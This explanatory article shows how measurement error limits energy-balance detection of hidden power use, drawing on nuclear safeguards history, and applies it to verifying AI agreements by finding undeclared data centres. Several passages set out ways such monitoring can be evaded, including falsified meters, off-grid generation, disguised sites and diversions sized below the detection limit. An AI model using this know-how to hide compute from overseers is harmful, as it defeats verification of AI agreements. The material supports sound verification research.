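# Why the amount of power that can be diverted undetected grows with total energy use

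## What an energy balance measures and what it can miss

An energy balance records how much energy enters a system over a stated period and where it goes. Engineers and statisticians draw up energy balances for systems ranging from a single factory to the whole world. An inspector can use one to look for hidden energy use. If more energy entered the system than the declared uses, losses and storage can explain, the difference may have gone to an undeclared data centre.

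Measurement error limits what the inspector can find this way. In a system that carries one terawatt, an error of 0.5 percent is 5 gigawatts, the output of several large power stations. World electricity generation averages about 3.6 terawatts and world energy supply about 20 terawatts, so an error of 0.1 percent is 3.6 gigawatts for electricity and 20 gigawatts for total energy. The inspector can't distinguish a hidden load smaller than the error from the error itself. If the error stays a fixed percentage while energy use grows, the amount of power that can be diverted undetected grows too.

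### Power and energy

Power is a rate, measured in watts, and energy is power added up over time. A heater of one kilowatt (1,000 watts) that runs for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour. Dividing a year's energy use in terawatt-hours (TWh) by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the average power in terawatts. World totals are often in exajoules (EJ), and one exajoule a year is an average of about 32 gigawatts. The throughput of an energy system is the average power flowing through it.

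A megawatt (MW) is a million watts. A 100 MW data centre can use as much power as 100,000 households, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025), so a megawatt serves roughly a thousand homes. A gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. The 140 data-centre schemes proposed in Britain might need 50 GW, which is 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*, so that peak is about 45 GW. A terawatt (TW) is a thousand gigawatts, or about 22 times the British peak.

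### The balance equation

The whole method rests on one subtraction:

**residual = supply − declared uses − losses − change in storage**

All the terms cover the same period. The change in storage is positive when batteries, reservoirs or fuel tanks end the period fuller than they began. With perfect measurement, the residual would equal the diversion, which is the energy someone takes from counted flows for an undeclared use. With real meters, the residual is the diversion plus the combined error of every entry.

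Take a town of 10,000 households over one day. The substation delivers 480 megawatt-hours (MWh), an average of 20 MW. Household meters record 240 MWh and the meters of shops and workshops 198 MWh, which makes 438 MWh of declared use. Wires and transformers turn 24 MWh into heat. The town's battery holds 6 MWh more at midnight than it did the midnight before. The residual is

480 − 438 − 24 − 6 = 12 MWh.

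That averages 0.5 MW over 24 hours. Somebody in the town is running a load of this size, and no customer meter records it.

Those readings were exact. If the substation meter instead reads 1 percent low, it records 475.2 MWh, the residual falls to 7.2 MWh, and the hidden load appears to be 300 kilowatts. If the meter reads 2.5 percent low, the residual is zero even though the load is still running. If the same town had no hidden user and the meter read 1 percent high, the residual would be nearly 5 MWh, which would look like a hidden load of about 200 kilowatts.

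No single meter records losses, so the inspector has to estimate them separately, from the resistance of the lines and the currents they carry. If the inspector instead calculates losses by subtracting metered use from the energy supplied, the residual is always zero and the hidden 12 MWh is counted among the town's losses.

Storage can greatly affect an energy balance taken over a day but has little effect over a year. Ember, an energy think tank, estimates in its *Global Electricity Review 2026* that the world deployed 250 gigawatt-hours of batteries in 2025. If all of them went from empty to full in a single day, they would absorb an average of 10 GW. Spread over a year, the average would be 29 MW. A longer period helps distinguish batteries from a hidden load, because a battery stops taking in energy when it is full, while a hidden load keeps drawing power. Some of this storage will be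 at sites an inspector would want to check. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics, writes in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres could hold 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030, partly because the load of an AI data centre can swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second.

### How large the flows are

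Published world totals depend on what the compilers count. In the table below, the lower total for all energy comes from the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), and the higher one is an IEA figure reported in Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026). For electricity, Ember's exact total comes from Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026), and the lower figure, which is for consumption, comes from the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*. The average powers and the last column are converted from the yearly figures.

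| Flow in 2025 | Energy over the year | Average power | Growth on 2024 | A tenth of one percent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World energy supply | over 600 EJ | about 19 TW | 1.7% | 19 GW | Energy Institute |
| World energy consumption | 655 EJ | 20.8 TW | 1.3% | 21 GW | Bayern Innovativ |
| Electricity, Ember's total | 31,779 TWh | 3.63 TW | 2.8% | 3.6 GW | Argus Media |
| Electricity consumption | 28,600 TWh | 3.26 TW | 3% | 3.3 GW | IEA |
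| Data centres | 485 TWh | 55 GW | 17% | 0.06 GW | IEA |

The two totals for world energy differ by up to 1.7 TW, about thirty times the average power draw of all the world's data centres. Most of that gap probably comes from differing definitions rather than faulty meters, so an inspector would have to settle the definitions before interpreting a residual. The electricity totals differ by about 360 GW, presumably mainly because power stations use some of what they generate and grids lose some in delivery.

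Electricity demand is growing faster than total energy demand. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) puts its average growth over the last decade at 2.8 percent a year. At that rate, demand doubles in about 25 years, and an error that stayed a fixed percentage of demand would double too. The agency forecasts growth of 3.6 percent for 2026 and 3.8 percent for 2027. Electricity demand rose by 849 TWh in 2025 by Ember's count, or 97 GW on average. The Energy Institute's figure of 1.7 percent growth for all energy is equivalent to about 10 EJ, or some 320 GW. That one-year increase in the world's energy supply was nearly six times the power that all data centres drew.

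Energy use by data centres is growing even faster, from a small base. They used about 415 TWh in 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*, and 485 TWh in 2025. Consumption at AI-focused sites rose by 50 percent that year. The IEA projected that data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030, an average of 108 GW. Its later *World Energy Outlook 2026* raises the projection to 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*.

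The 55 GW that data centres used in 2025 is about 1.5 percent of the electricity generation in the table and 0.3 percent of the world energy supply. An error of 0.3 percent in a world energy balance would be as large as the power use of every data centre on Earth. Inspectors would draw up balances for smaller areas, but even on a grid the size of Britain's, 1 percent of the peak is 450 MW, more than the power use of four 100 MW data centres.

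An energy balance measures energy used, but figures for data centres often refer to capacity. The world's data centres have a capacity of about 120 GW, according to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, a Turkish report on the IEA's outlook, so on average they draw less than half of it. A hidden site that runs at half its capacity adds only that half to the residual.

### Why look for computation through energy

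Every operation in a chip switches transistors, and every switch turns a little electrical energy into heat. More efficient chips use less energy per operation, but they still use some. A very large computation must therefore draw a lot of power, regardless of where the machines are or what software they run.

Because of that link, monitoring energy could help enforce agreements on AI. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists it among ten methods for finding unauthorised data centres and training runs. Training is the computation that produces an AI model, and it is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A government could monitor passively, with grid data obtained through espionage, or actively, with devices that measure activity on the grid. If it knows how much energy reaches a data centre, it can estimate the number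 of FLOP by multiplying that energy by the operations the chips perform per unit of energy. Wasil and colleagues cite a precedent in economics, where researchers have compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and suspected exaggeration where the two diverged. They also acknowledge that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². To enforce this, members would first have to find the world's AI chips. The paper lists "power consumption monitoring" as one way to do so, along with supply-chain tracking, mandatory reporting, whistleblowers and inspections at short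 notice. The draft would also ban any group of chips outside monitored facilities that is more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia. Sixteen H100s draw on the order of ten kilowatts, far less than the hidden load in the example town, so an energy balance cannot detect a violation of that size. It can only help find large sites, or many small ones that together draw a lot of power.

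The use of a power meter depends on where it is installed. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate the task of accounting for all the work done in known data centres from the task of making sure that no hidden ones exist. Their power meters serve the first task by helping to estimate how much computation took place inside known AI data centres, for comparison with what the operator declared. A balance over a whole grid serves the second task, finding hidden sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would rather track chips from the factory onwards than rely on detecting secret data centres, because covert sites may be hard to find, distributed training lets many sites work as one, and few companies make the chips. In all these proposals, power monitoring is one check among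 several.

### Assumptions

The method assumes that nobody falsifies the meters. A diverter who controlled the substation in the example town could erase the residual by setting its meter 2.5 percent low, and a falsified customer meter or an inflated estimate of losses would do the same. The inspector also needs access to the readings. The IEA estimates that open-data policies cover only 10 percent of the world's electricity consumption, so in most places the inspector would have to get access through an agreement or intelligence work.

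Even accurate meters record only how much energy a site uses, not what the energy is used for. If the owner of a data centre declares it as an aluminium smelter and reports its consumption correctly, the balance still closes. Wasil and colleagues mention this kind of disguise as a way around energy monitoring. Only a visit or other evidence about the site can expose it.

The other assumption is that the diverted energy comes from recorded flows. Suppose a second hidden load in the town draws 5 MW from its own generator, which burns gas from an unrecorded well. Its energy is missing from both the supply and use totals, so the residual stays at 12 MWh however large the load is. Better meters on the recorded flows would not detect this undeclared off-grid generation.

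Openly built data centres with their own generators are becoming common. The IEA estimates that 15 to 27 GW of onsite gas generation may power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States, where developers face long waits for grid connections. Reliable onsite power is expensive because the operator has to build 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the load requires. The IEA follows these projects by satellite, but they show that gigawatts of computing can run on electricity that never passes through a grid's meters.

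Whether such a site escapes detection depends on what the inspector's balance includes. An electricity balance misses a generator that burns gas from a metered pipeline, but a balance of all energy counts the gas. A data centre inside a power station, another evasion that Wasil and colleagues list, can take its electricity before the meter that records the station's output, so again only a balance that includes the fuel might reveal it. However, including all energy makes the site harder to find, because the inspector is then looking for the same few gigawatts in a flow of 20 TW instead of 3.6 TW.

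## Why the detection limit rises with throughput

Because of measurement error, the residual is almost never exactly zero, so an inspector needs a threshold above which it counts as evidence of a diversion. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but causes the inspector to miss more diversions.

Nuclear material accountants draw up the same kind of balance and have the same difficulty. Vaden, Benedict and colleagues describe in *Material Accountancy in an Electrometallurgical Fuel Conditioning Facility* how a plant in Idaho chopped up 58 fuel elements containing 4.2 kg of uranium. By the plant's accounts, 5.8 grams more uranium left the chopping machine than entered it. The machine can't have created uranium, so the difference came from errors in the weights and estimates. The staff accepted the result because they had calculated that such errors could plausibly produce a difference of up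 to 66 grams. An energy balance can also leave a negative residual, with more energy apparently used than supplied.

### From the residual to the detection limit

The standard deviation of the residual, written s, describes how far measurement error typically moves the residual from its true value. If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the residual falls within s of the true value about 68 percent of the time and within 2s about 95 percent of the time. The true value is zero when no power is diverted. A diversion of D watts raises it to D and shifts the whole curve by the same amount.

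The inspector raises an alarm when the residual exceeds a threshold. Only large positive residuals count, because a diversion always makes the residual larger. The inspector can raise an alarm when there is no diversion (a Type I error) or miss a diversion that exists (a Type II error). Radiochemists have used this kind of test since at least 1962 to decide whether a sample contains a radioactive substance, according to a manual chapter from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2015).

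The false-alarm rate determines the threshold. A normally distributed error exceeds 1.645 standard deviations 5 percent of the time, so a false-alarm rate of 5 percent requires

**threshold = 1.645 s.**

The required chance of detection then determines the detection limit. For the residual to exceed the threshold 95 percent of the time, the centre of the shifted curve has to lie another 1.645 s above the threshold:

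**detection limit = 1.645 s + 1.645 s = 3.29 s.**

A diversion exactly as large as the threshold triggers an alarm only half the time, because the error is as likely to lower the residual as to raise it, so the detection limit is twice the threshold.

Definitions of the detection limit used to vary widely. In 1968 the chemist Lloyd Currie applied eight common ones to the same measurement of a radioactive source and got answers that differed by a factor of nearly 1,000. *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination*, an account of his paper by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, credits him with the definitions that laboratories and regulators have since adopted. He gave the factors 1.645 and 3.29 for a 5 percent chance of each type of error.

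The factor 3.29 applies if the inspector knows both s and what the residual would be without a diversion. If the inspector has to estimate that residual from one earlier balance with an equally large independent error, the two errors combine and Currie's factor rises to 4.65. The shape of the error distribution usually matters less. For example, if the error were equally likely to take any value between two bounds, the factor would be 3.12.

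To see how the limit depends on the size of the energy system, let P be the throughput and let e be the relative error of the balance, which is s divided by P. Then s = eP, and

**detection limit = 3.29 eP.**

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) once used the same formula for plutonium plants, according to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005). If e stays the same while P doubles, the limit doubles. Choosing different error rates changes the factor, but the limit stays proportional to eP. For example, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent and the same 95 percent chance of detection, the factor is 3.97.

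### The limit in watts

The table below gives the detection limit for three relative errors. The errors and the throughput of 10,000 TW are illustrative. That throughput is 500 times the present world energy supply, which would take about 370 years to reach it at 1.7 percent growth a year.

| Relative error of the balance | World electricity, 3.6 TW | World energy, 20 TW | Hypothetical economy, 10,000 TW |
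|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 59 GW | 329 GW | 165 TW |
| 0.1% | 12 GW | 66 GW | 33 TW |
| 0.01% | 1.2 GW | 6.6 GW | 3.3 TW |

With an error of 0.5 percent, the limit for world electricity is slightly more than the 55 GW that all the world's data centres drew on average in 2025. With an error of 0.01 percent, the limit is about 1.2 GW, which is still the output of a large power station. In the hypothetical economy, the limit with an error of 0.01 percent is nearly as much power as the world now generates as electricity.

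An error of 0.1 percent gives a limit of about a third of one percent of throughput in every column. But a given computer needs the same number of watts whatever the total is. If the error stays at 0.1 percent and electricity demand grows by 2.8 percent a year, the limit of 12 GW rises by about 330 MW in the first year.

To keep the limit at 1 GW, the inspector would have to reduce the relative error as fast as throughput grows. The error could be at most 0.0084 percent at 3.6 TW, 0.0015 percent at 20 TW, and about 30 parts per billion at 10,000 TW.

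### Diversions below the detection limit

A diversion smaller than the detection limit can still trigger an alarm, because the chance of an alarm rises gradually with the size of the diversion. The next table shows this chance for world electricity, assuming a relative error of 0.1 percent (so s is 3.6 GW) and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

| Size of diversion | Power | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
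| None | 0 | 5% |
| 1 s | 3.6 GW | 26% |
| 1.645 s (the threshold) | 5.9 GW | 50% |
| 2 s | 7.2 GW | 64% |
| 2.5 s | 9.0 GW | 80% |
| 3.29 s (the detection limit) | 11.8 GW | 95% |

The percentages would be the same for a system of any size. The example town in the previous section had a throughput of 20 MW and a hidden load of 0.5 MW. If the town's balance has a relative error of 1 percent, s is 0.2 MW and the hidden load is 2.5 times s, so the inspector catches it 80 percent of the time. In a region with a throughput of 20 GW and the same relative error, s is 200 MW. A load of 0.5 MW would have almost no effect on the chance of an alarm, and a diverter could take 500 MW at the same 80 percent risk of being caught.

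A 26 percent chance of an alarm may deter someone who has a lot to lose, but probably not someone who expects to explain the alarm away, because everyone knows that one balance in twenty raises an alarm even when no power has been diverted. Deterrence therefore depends on what the inspector does after an alarm.

Lyman argues that inspectors should accept more false alarms. In the 1970s, advisers to the IAEA set guidelines of 5 percent false alarms and 90 to 95 percent detection, which he considers too lax for plutonium now that terrorists might want it. He notes that people accept occasional false alarms from airport security for a similar reason. An energy inspector who accepted a false-alarm rate of 20 percent would catch a diversion of one standard deviation 56 percent of the time instead of 26 percent. But the diversion caught 95 percent of the time would fall by only about a quarter,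 from 3.29 to 2.49 standard deviations. If the relative error stayed fixed, ten years of growth in energy use at 2.8 percent a year would cancel that gain.

More false alarms also make each alarm less informative. Suppose that one balance in a hundred hides a diversion as large as the original detection limit of 3.29 s. Out of 1,000 balances, nearly all of the ten that hide a diversion raise an alarm. About 50 of the other 990, or 5 percent, raise a false alarm, so only about one alarm in six is genuine. With a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, it would be about one in twenty. An inspector who chose the higher rate would need a way to follow up alarms with little effort.

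### Independent and shared errors

So far e has been a fixed number, but whether it stays fixed as energy use grows depends on how the errors of individual meters add up. Bonner, Burr and colleagues (2017) stress in *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards* that random and systematic errors must be estimated separately because they propagate differently, for instance when measurements are summed. In an energy balance, the corresponding distinction is between independent and shared errors.

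Suppose that N meters each read a power p, so that the throughput is P = Np. If each meter has an independent error with a standard deviation of eᵢ as a fraction of its reading, some meters will read high and others low. The errors partly offset each other. To combine independent errors, a statistician adds their variances, which are the squares of their standard deviations. Each meter contributes a variance of (eᵢp)², so N meters contribute N(eᵢp)², and the standard deviation of the sum is

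**s = eᵢ p √N.**

Now suppose that all the meters have the same error, with a standard deviation of eₛ as a fraction of the reading. If one meter reads high, they all do. Nothing offsets the error, so it adds up in proportion to the number of meters:

**s = eₛ p N = eₛ P.**

If the meters' errors are independent, the relative error of the total is eᵢ/√N, which falls as the number of meters grows. A shared error keeps the relative error of the total at eₛ however many meters there are, so the detection limit is proportional to throughput.

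Suppose 3.6 million meters each read 1 MW, for a total of 3.6 TW. If each meter has an independent error of 0.5 percent, or 5 kW, the standard deviation of the total is 5 kW times the square root of 3.6 million, or about 9.5 MW. A shared error of 0.1 percent is only 1 kW per meter, but it adds up to 3.6 GW, almost 400 times that standard deviation.

The next table extends the example to other numbers of meters and gives the detection limit that each error would produce on its own.

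| Number of 1 MW meters | Throughput | Limit with independent errors of 0.5% | Limit with a shared error of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 MW | 0.08 MW | 0.08 MW |
| 3,600 | 3.6 GW | 1 MW | 12 MW |
| 3.6 million | 3.6 TW | 31 MW | 12 GW |
| 20 million | 20 TW | 74 MW | 66 GW |
| 10 billion | 10,000 TW | 1.6 GW | 33 TW |

If all errors were independent, an inspector could find a diversion of 1.6 GW even in the 10,000 TW economy. But with a shared error of 0.1 percent, the inspector could miss a diversion of 12 GW in today's electricity system.

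Real meters have both kinds of error. The variances add again, so that

**s = p √(N eᵢ² + N² eₛ²).**

The shared part of the error is the larger one once N exceeds (eᵢ/eₛ)², which is 25 meters for the errors in the table. Even if the shared error were only 0.001 percent, it would dominate beyond 250,000 meters. The limit grows roughly with the square root of throughput in a small system with few meters, then becomes proportional to throughput as the system grows and the shared error dominates.

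Even a weak correlation between the meters' errors has this effect. Suppose the correlation between any two meters' errors is 0.01, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means they are identical. With 3.6 million 1 MW meters, each with an error of 0.5 percent, s is 1.8 GW, about 190 times its value for independent errors. An inspector who tests pairs of meters could easily overlook such a weak correlation.

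### How energy use grows

Even independent errors follow the square-root rule only if energy use grows because meters are added. If the same number of meters each carry more power, eᵢp√N grows in proportion to p. Doubling the power in the example system raises the independent error from 9.5 MW to 13 MW if 3.6 million meters are added, but to 19 MW if each existing meter carries twice as much. For the same total power, a few large meters also produce more independent error than many small ones. If 3,600 meters of 1 GW carried the 3.6 TW, an error of 0.5 percent in each would combine to 300 MW.

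The limit could also grow more slowly. All these cases use errors that are a fixed percentage of the reading, but some instruments have errors of a fixed size. *Inventory Difference Calculations* (Lechner, 1981), a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives the example of a scale that is as likely to be a gram off with a heavy object as with a light one. If power meters worked like that, with independent errors, doubling the power through each one would not raise the detection limit.

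Many errors affect some of the meters but not all of them. Suppose the 3.6 million meters are divided equally among 100 designs, each with its own error of 0.1 percent. Meters of the same design share the same error, but the errors of different designs partly cancel, so s is 360 MW instead of 3.6 GW. As the system grows, s grows in proportion to throughput if manufacturers keep to the same 100 designs, but only with the square root of throughput if the number of designs grows in proportion to the number of meters.

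### Errors that persist over time

The same arithmetic applies to repeated readings of one meter. Los Alamos Science (1980), the magazine of a US nuclear weapons laboratory, uses the model

**m = M(1 + ε + η),**

where M is the true quantity and m the measured one. The error ε changes with every measurement, while the calibration error η stays the same until someone recalibrates the instrument. The magazine applies the model to an idealised plant that processes 25 batches of nuclear material a day, with standard deviations of 2 percent for ε and 0.5 percent for η. For the total that one instrument measures, the relative error is 2.1 percent after a single batch and 0.64 percent after a day. After a month of 750 batches, it has only fallen to 0.51 percent. The varying error has almost averaged out by then, and the calibration error is as large as it was at the start.

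A longer period therefore removes little error from an energy balance once the varying part has averaged out. Recalibrating helps if each recalibration brings a new, independent error. With daily recalibration in the idealised plant, the relative error after a month would be about 0.12 percent. In a simulation of a real plant's design, Los Alamos Science found that inspectors with poor measurements had a 25 percent chance of detecting the loss of 10 kg of plutonium after 24 balances. With better measurements, including regular recalibration, the chance was 90 percent. However, recalibrating against the same faulty reference every time does not remove the error.

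A persistent error also changes what the false-alarm rate means. The formula for the detection limit treats the shared error as random, but it may be an unknown constant. Lechner objects to treating such a constant as random without further evidence, and recommends studying it long enough to learn how it behaves. Suppose an inspector of the 3.6 TW system assumes a relative error of 0.1 percent and sets the threshold at 5.9 GW, but every supply meter actually reads 0.2 percent high. The residual will then be about 7.2 GW too large each year, causing a false alarm every year instead of one year in twenty. Supply meters that read low would hide a diversion, as the substation meter does in the example town.

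### Errors common to supply and use

A shared error does less harm when it affects both sides of the balance. Let S be the energy supplied and U the metered use, both as average powers. Suppose that all meters have a common relative error c, that the supply meters have a further error a, and that the meters of users have a further error b. The error in the residual is then

**c(S − U) + aS − bU.**

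The common error c applies only to the difference between supply and metered use, while the one-sided errors a and b apply to the whole flow.

Suppose the supply is 3,600 GW, the metered use is 3,300 GW, and the losses, which the inspector calculates separately, are 300 GW. If every meter reads 0.1 percent high, the supply looks 3.6 GW too large and the use 3.3 GW too large. These errors mostly cancel, so the residual is wrong by only 0.3 GW. If only the supply meters read 0.1 percent high, the residual is wrong by the full 3.6 GW. If supply and use have independent errors of 0.1 percent, the standard deviation of the residual is 4.9 GW and the detection limit is 16 GW.

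The common error still largely cancels when power is diverted. If 5 GW of the supply goes to a hidden data centre, an error of 0.1 percent changes the apparent size of that load by 5 MW.

Lechner found opportunities for this kind of cancellation in nuclear fuel factories. Some factories ship uranium with the same composition as the uranium they received, so the staff can use one composition figure for both. An error in that figure affects only the difference between receipts and shipments. Los Alamos Science makes a similar point about stocks. If technicians measure the opening and closing stock with the same calibration, and the two are equal, the calibration error cancels. In an energy balance, a gauge that reads 1 percent high causes no error if the gas store is as full at the end of the year as at the beginning. If the stock has fallen by 40 percent of the store's capacity, the error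 is 1 percent of that fall.

It is easy to overestimate how much error cancels. At the factory that Lechner visited, staff added up incoming and outgoing quantities before applying the shared error, as if one error covered them all. In his example, the factory uses four reference standards, each with its own error, and the net quantities measured against them are +50, −70, +100 and −70 units. The factory's method would apply a single error to their sum, +10 units. Because the four errors are independent, the right figure is the square root of 50² + 70² + 100² + 70², or about 149 units, so the factory's method would understate the uncertainty by a factor of 15.

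An energy inspector can make the same mistake by assuming that meters at power stations and meters in homes share an error. The inspector has to show that both errors come from the same source before subtracting one from the other.

### Where one-sided errors come from

Calibration is one likely source of error shared by many meters. A utility checks its meters against a reference meter, which a laboratory has checked against a better one, and so on up to a national standard. An error at any step passes down to every meter below it. The error mostly cancels if it affects both the power stations' meters and the customers' meters, but enters the residual in full if it affects only one group. The national standard is therefore less of a concern than a faulty reference further down the chain, such as one in a workshop that tests only household meters.

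Meter design can also cause errors that many meters share. Power stations use transformers to reduce very large currents to a level that a meter can handle, while household meters measure current directly. If a common type of transformer delivers slightly too little current, many stations will seem to supply less energy than they do, and household meters will have no matching error. A popular household meter might instead undercount the irregular currents that some electronic equipment draws, which would add energy that customers had openly used to the residual.

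Errors in the calculated losses also affect only one side of the balance. The resistance of copper and aluminium wires rises by about 0.4 percent for each degree Celsius. If the 300 GW of losses in the example all came from resistance and the calculation assumed wires 5 degrees too warm, it would overstate the losses by about 2 percent, or 6 GW. A diversion of 6 GW would then leave no residual. Mistakes about current can cause larger errors, because losses rise with the square of the current. If a line carries half its average current for half the day and one and a half times the average for the other half, its losses are 25 percent higher than a calculation from the average current would give. Since the same calculation would normally cover many lines, errors like these would not average out.

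Some legitimate uses have no meter. A utility may estimate the consumption of its street lamps by multiplying their number by their rated power and the hours of darkness. If the rating for one type of lamp is wrong, the error has the same direction for every lamp of that type. Suppose unmetered loads make up 1 percent of a 3.6 TW system, or 36 GW, and the estimate is 10 percent off. The residual is then wrong by 3.6 GW, as much as from a 0.1 percent error in every supply meter. Replacing all the meters with perfect ones would not reduce this error, because none of them measures these loads.

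## What happened when plutonium plants grew

Nuclear inspectors faced a rising detection limit decades ago, when plutonium plants began to grow. A reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel from reactors and separates out the plutonium, which can be used in new fuel or weapons. The IAEA first inspected one in 1969, at West Valley in New York (Ehinger and Johnson, *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards*, 2009). The IAEA's most difficult case is Rokkasho, a plant in northern Japan with a planned capacity of 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year.

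### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear accountants call the residual of their balance material unaccounted for, or MUF. They start with the plutonium in the plant at the beginning of a period, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with a measurement of what remains:

**MUF = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock.**

Innocent causes of a positive MUF include powder that sticks to equipment, scrap that is hard to measure, and incompetent operators (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, 2014).

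Inspectors aim to detect the loss of one significant quantity, which for plutonium is 8 kg. The IAEA judges that someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive from roughly this amount. According to Jones (2020), in *Can Bulk Nuclear Fuel Facilities Be Effectively Safeguarded?*, the agency also wants to detect the loss within a month if the plutonium is already separated from spent fuel. A bomb takes the same amount of plutonium whether it comes from a small plant or a large one, so the goal stays at 8 kg as plants grow.

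### Miller's calculation

In a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington advocacy group, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated how far Rokkasho would fall short of that goal. Lyman reports that Miller assumed one inventory a year and a relative error of 1 percent, which the IAEA then expected of reprocessing plants. The formula 3.29 eP gave a detection limit of 246 kg of plutonium, or more than 30 significant quantities.

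That limit implies a throughput of about 7,500 kg of plutonium a year and a standard deviation of about 75 kg. Someone who took 8 kg over the year, enough for a single bomb, would set off an alarm about 6 percent of the time, when the false-alarm rate is already 5 percent. The yearly balance would therefore be almost useless for detecting such a theft.

Early US assessments found the same difficulty. At a plant that handled 1,500 kg of plutonium a year, inspectors could meet the detection goals for slow diversions only if the designers built in features to help them. At plants that handled 8,000 to 10,000 kg a year, inspectors would need further capabilities. The United States had by then built a plant of about that size at Barnwell, South Carolina, which could take 5 tonnes of spent fuel a day. Ehinger and Johnson write that its throughput and measurement capabilities strained the IAEA's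 goals. The plant closed in 1983, after a presidential directive had suspended commercial reprocessing.

The next table applies Miller's assumptions to other plants. The smallest, at Karlsruhe in Germany, ran from 1971 to 1990 and produced around 300 kg of plutonium a year. The last column gives the relative error that would lower the limit to 8 kg.

| Plant | Plutonium per year | Limit with a 1% error | Significant quantities | Error needed for a limit of 8 kg |
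|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karlsruhe | 300 kg | 9.9 kg | 1.2 | 0.81% |
| Medium plant in the US assessments | 1,500 kg | 49 kg | 6 | 0.16% |
| Rokkasho, as Miller calculated it | about 7,500 kg | 246 kg | 31 | 0.032% |
| Largest plant in the US assessments | 10,000 kg | 329 kg | 41 | 0.024% |

Yearly accounts at Karlsruhe would nearly have met the goal with a 1 percent measurement error. Rokkasho handles 25 times as much plutonium, so its operator would have to measure about 25 times more accurately to do equally well.

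Shirley Johnson, Ehinger's co-author, once headed the IAEA's safeguards project for Rokkasho, and her figures are close to Miller's. Kuperman and colleagues quote her calculation that a 1 percent error on 8,000 kg of plutonium a year is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. That 80 kg is one standard deviation, so the detection limit is 263 kg. She acknowledged in 2006 that an error of 0.7 to 0.8 percent would still leave the system far from its goal. At 8,000 kg a year, an error in that range would give a limit of 184 to 211 kg.

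The IAEA conceded that accounting couldn't meet the 8 kg goal at such plants. For a time it used a weaker target based on what current measurement techniques could detect. Because the 3.29 formula set this target, it rose with plant size, and a large plant could meet it while losing many bombs' worth of plutonium. The agency's 1991 criteria no longer included the target. Lyman notes that some saw its removal as a return to stricter standards, but he suspects it also helped hide how poorly the accounts performed.

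### Plutonium left in the equipment

The Plutonium Fuel Production Facility at Tokai, also in Japan, mixed plutonium and uranium into reactor fuel. Soon after it opened in 1988, the operators noticed that an unusual amount of powder was sticking inside the gloveboxes, the sealed enclosures where they handled the material. By 1994, according to Lyman, the plant's MUF had grown to about 69 kg.

The operator and Los Alamos had designed an instrument to measure the powder without opening the gloveboxes, but the overall uncertainty was about 15 percent. For 69 kg, that is about 10 kg, more than a significant quantity. Even if all the missing plutonium was in the gloveboxes, the IAEA could not rule out with 95 percent confidence that someone had taken 8 kg, so it wanted the operator to cut the gloveboxes open and measure the powder directly.

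The operator resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute made the discrepancy public in 1994. It then shut the plant down, cleaned out and replaced the old gloveboxes for $100 million, and installed better instruments. In November 1996 it announced that the MUF was below 10 kg. Kuperman and colleagues add that this remainder was still at least one significant quantity.

Tokai also had fuel scrap that contained 100 to 150 kg of plutonium, according to press reports from the mid-1990s. Moisture and light elements in the scrap interfered with the measuring instruments, and the error for heavily contaminated scrap was 10 to 50 percent. A 10 percent error on 150 kg gives a detection limit of 49 kg, or about six significant quantities. The IAEA asked the operator to purify the scrap so that a laboratory could analyse it more precisely. The two formally agreed on a five-year programme in 1998.

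Staff dismantling a fuel plant at Cadarache in France also found more plutonium than expected. When the plant closed in 2004, its owner estimated that about 8 kg of plutonium remained in the gloveboxes. Kuperman and colleagues report that workers had collected 22 kg by October 2009, and that the French Atomic Energy Commission thought the total might reach 39 kg.

The amount of stuck powder also depends on the equipment and on how often staff clean it, so none of this proves that the amount is proportional to a plant's throughput. But the powder always makes the MUF larger, so its effect builds up from year to year, as a shared error does.

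### The shipper-receiver difference

The accounts of the Tokai reprocessing plant had a different weakness. Nobody can weigh the plutonium in a spent fuel element before dissolving it, so the amount shipped to the plant is an estimate. The shipper-receiver difference is this estimate minus the amount the plant measures.

In January 2003, Japan admitted that the difference had reached 206 kg since the plant opened in 1977. This was about 25 significant quantities and nearly 3 percent of all the plutonium that the plant had supposedly processed. A few months later, it revised the figure:

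| Part of the difference | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Discarded with high-level liquid waste | 106 kg |
| Decayed into americium-241 | 29 kg |
| Left in the metal tubes that had held the fuel | 12 kg |
| Still unexplained | 59 kg |
| Total | 206 kg |

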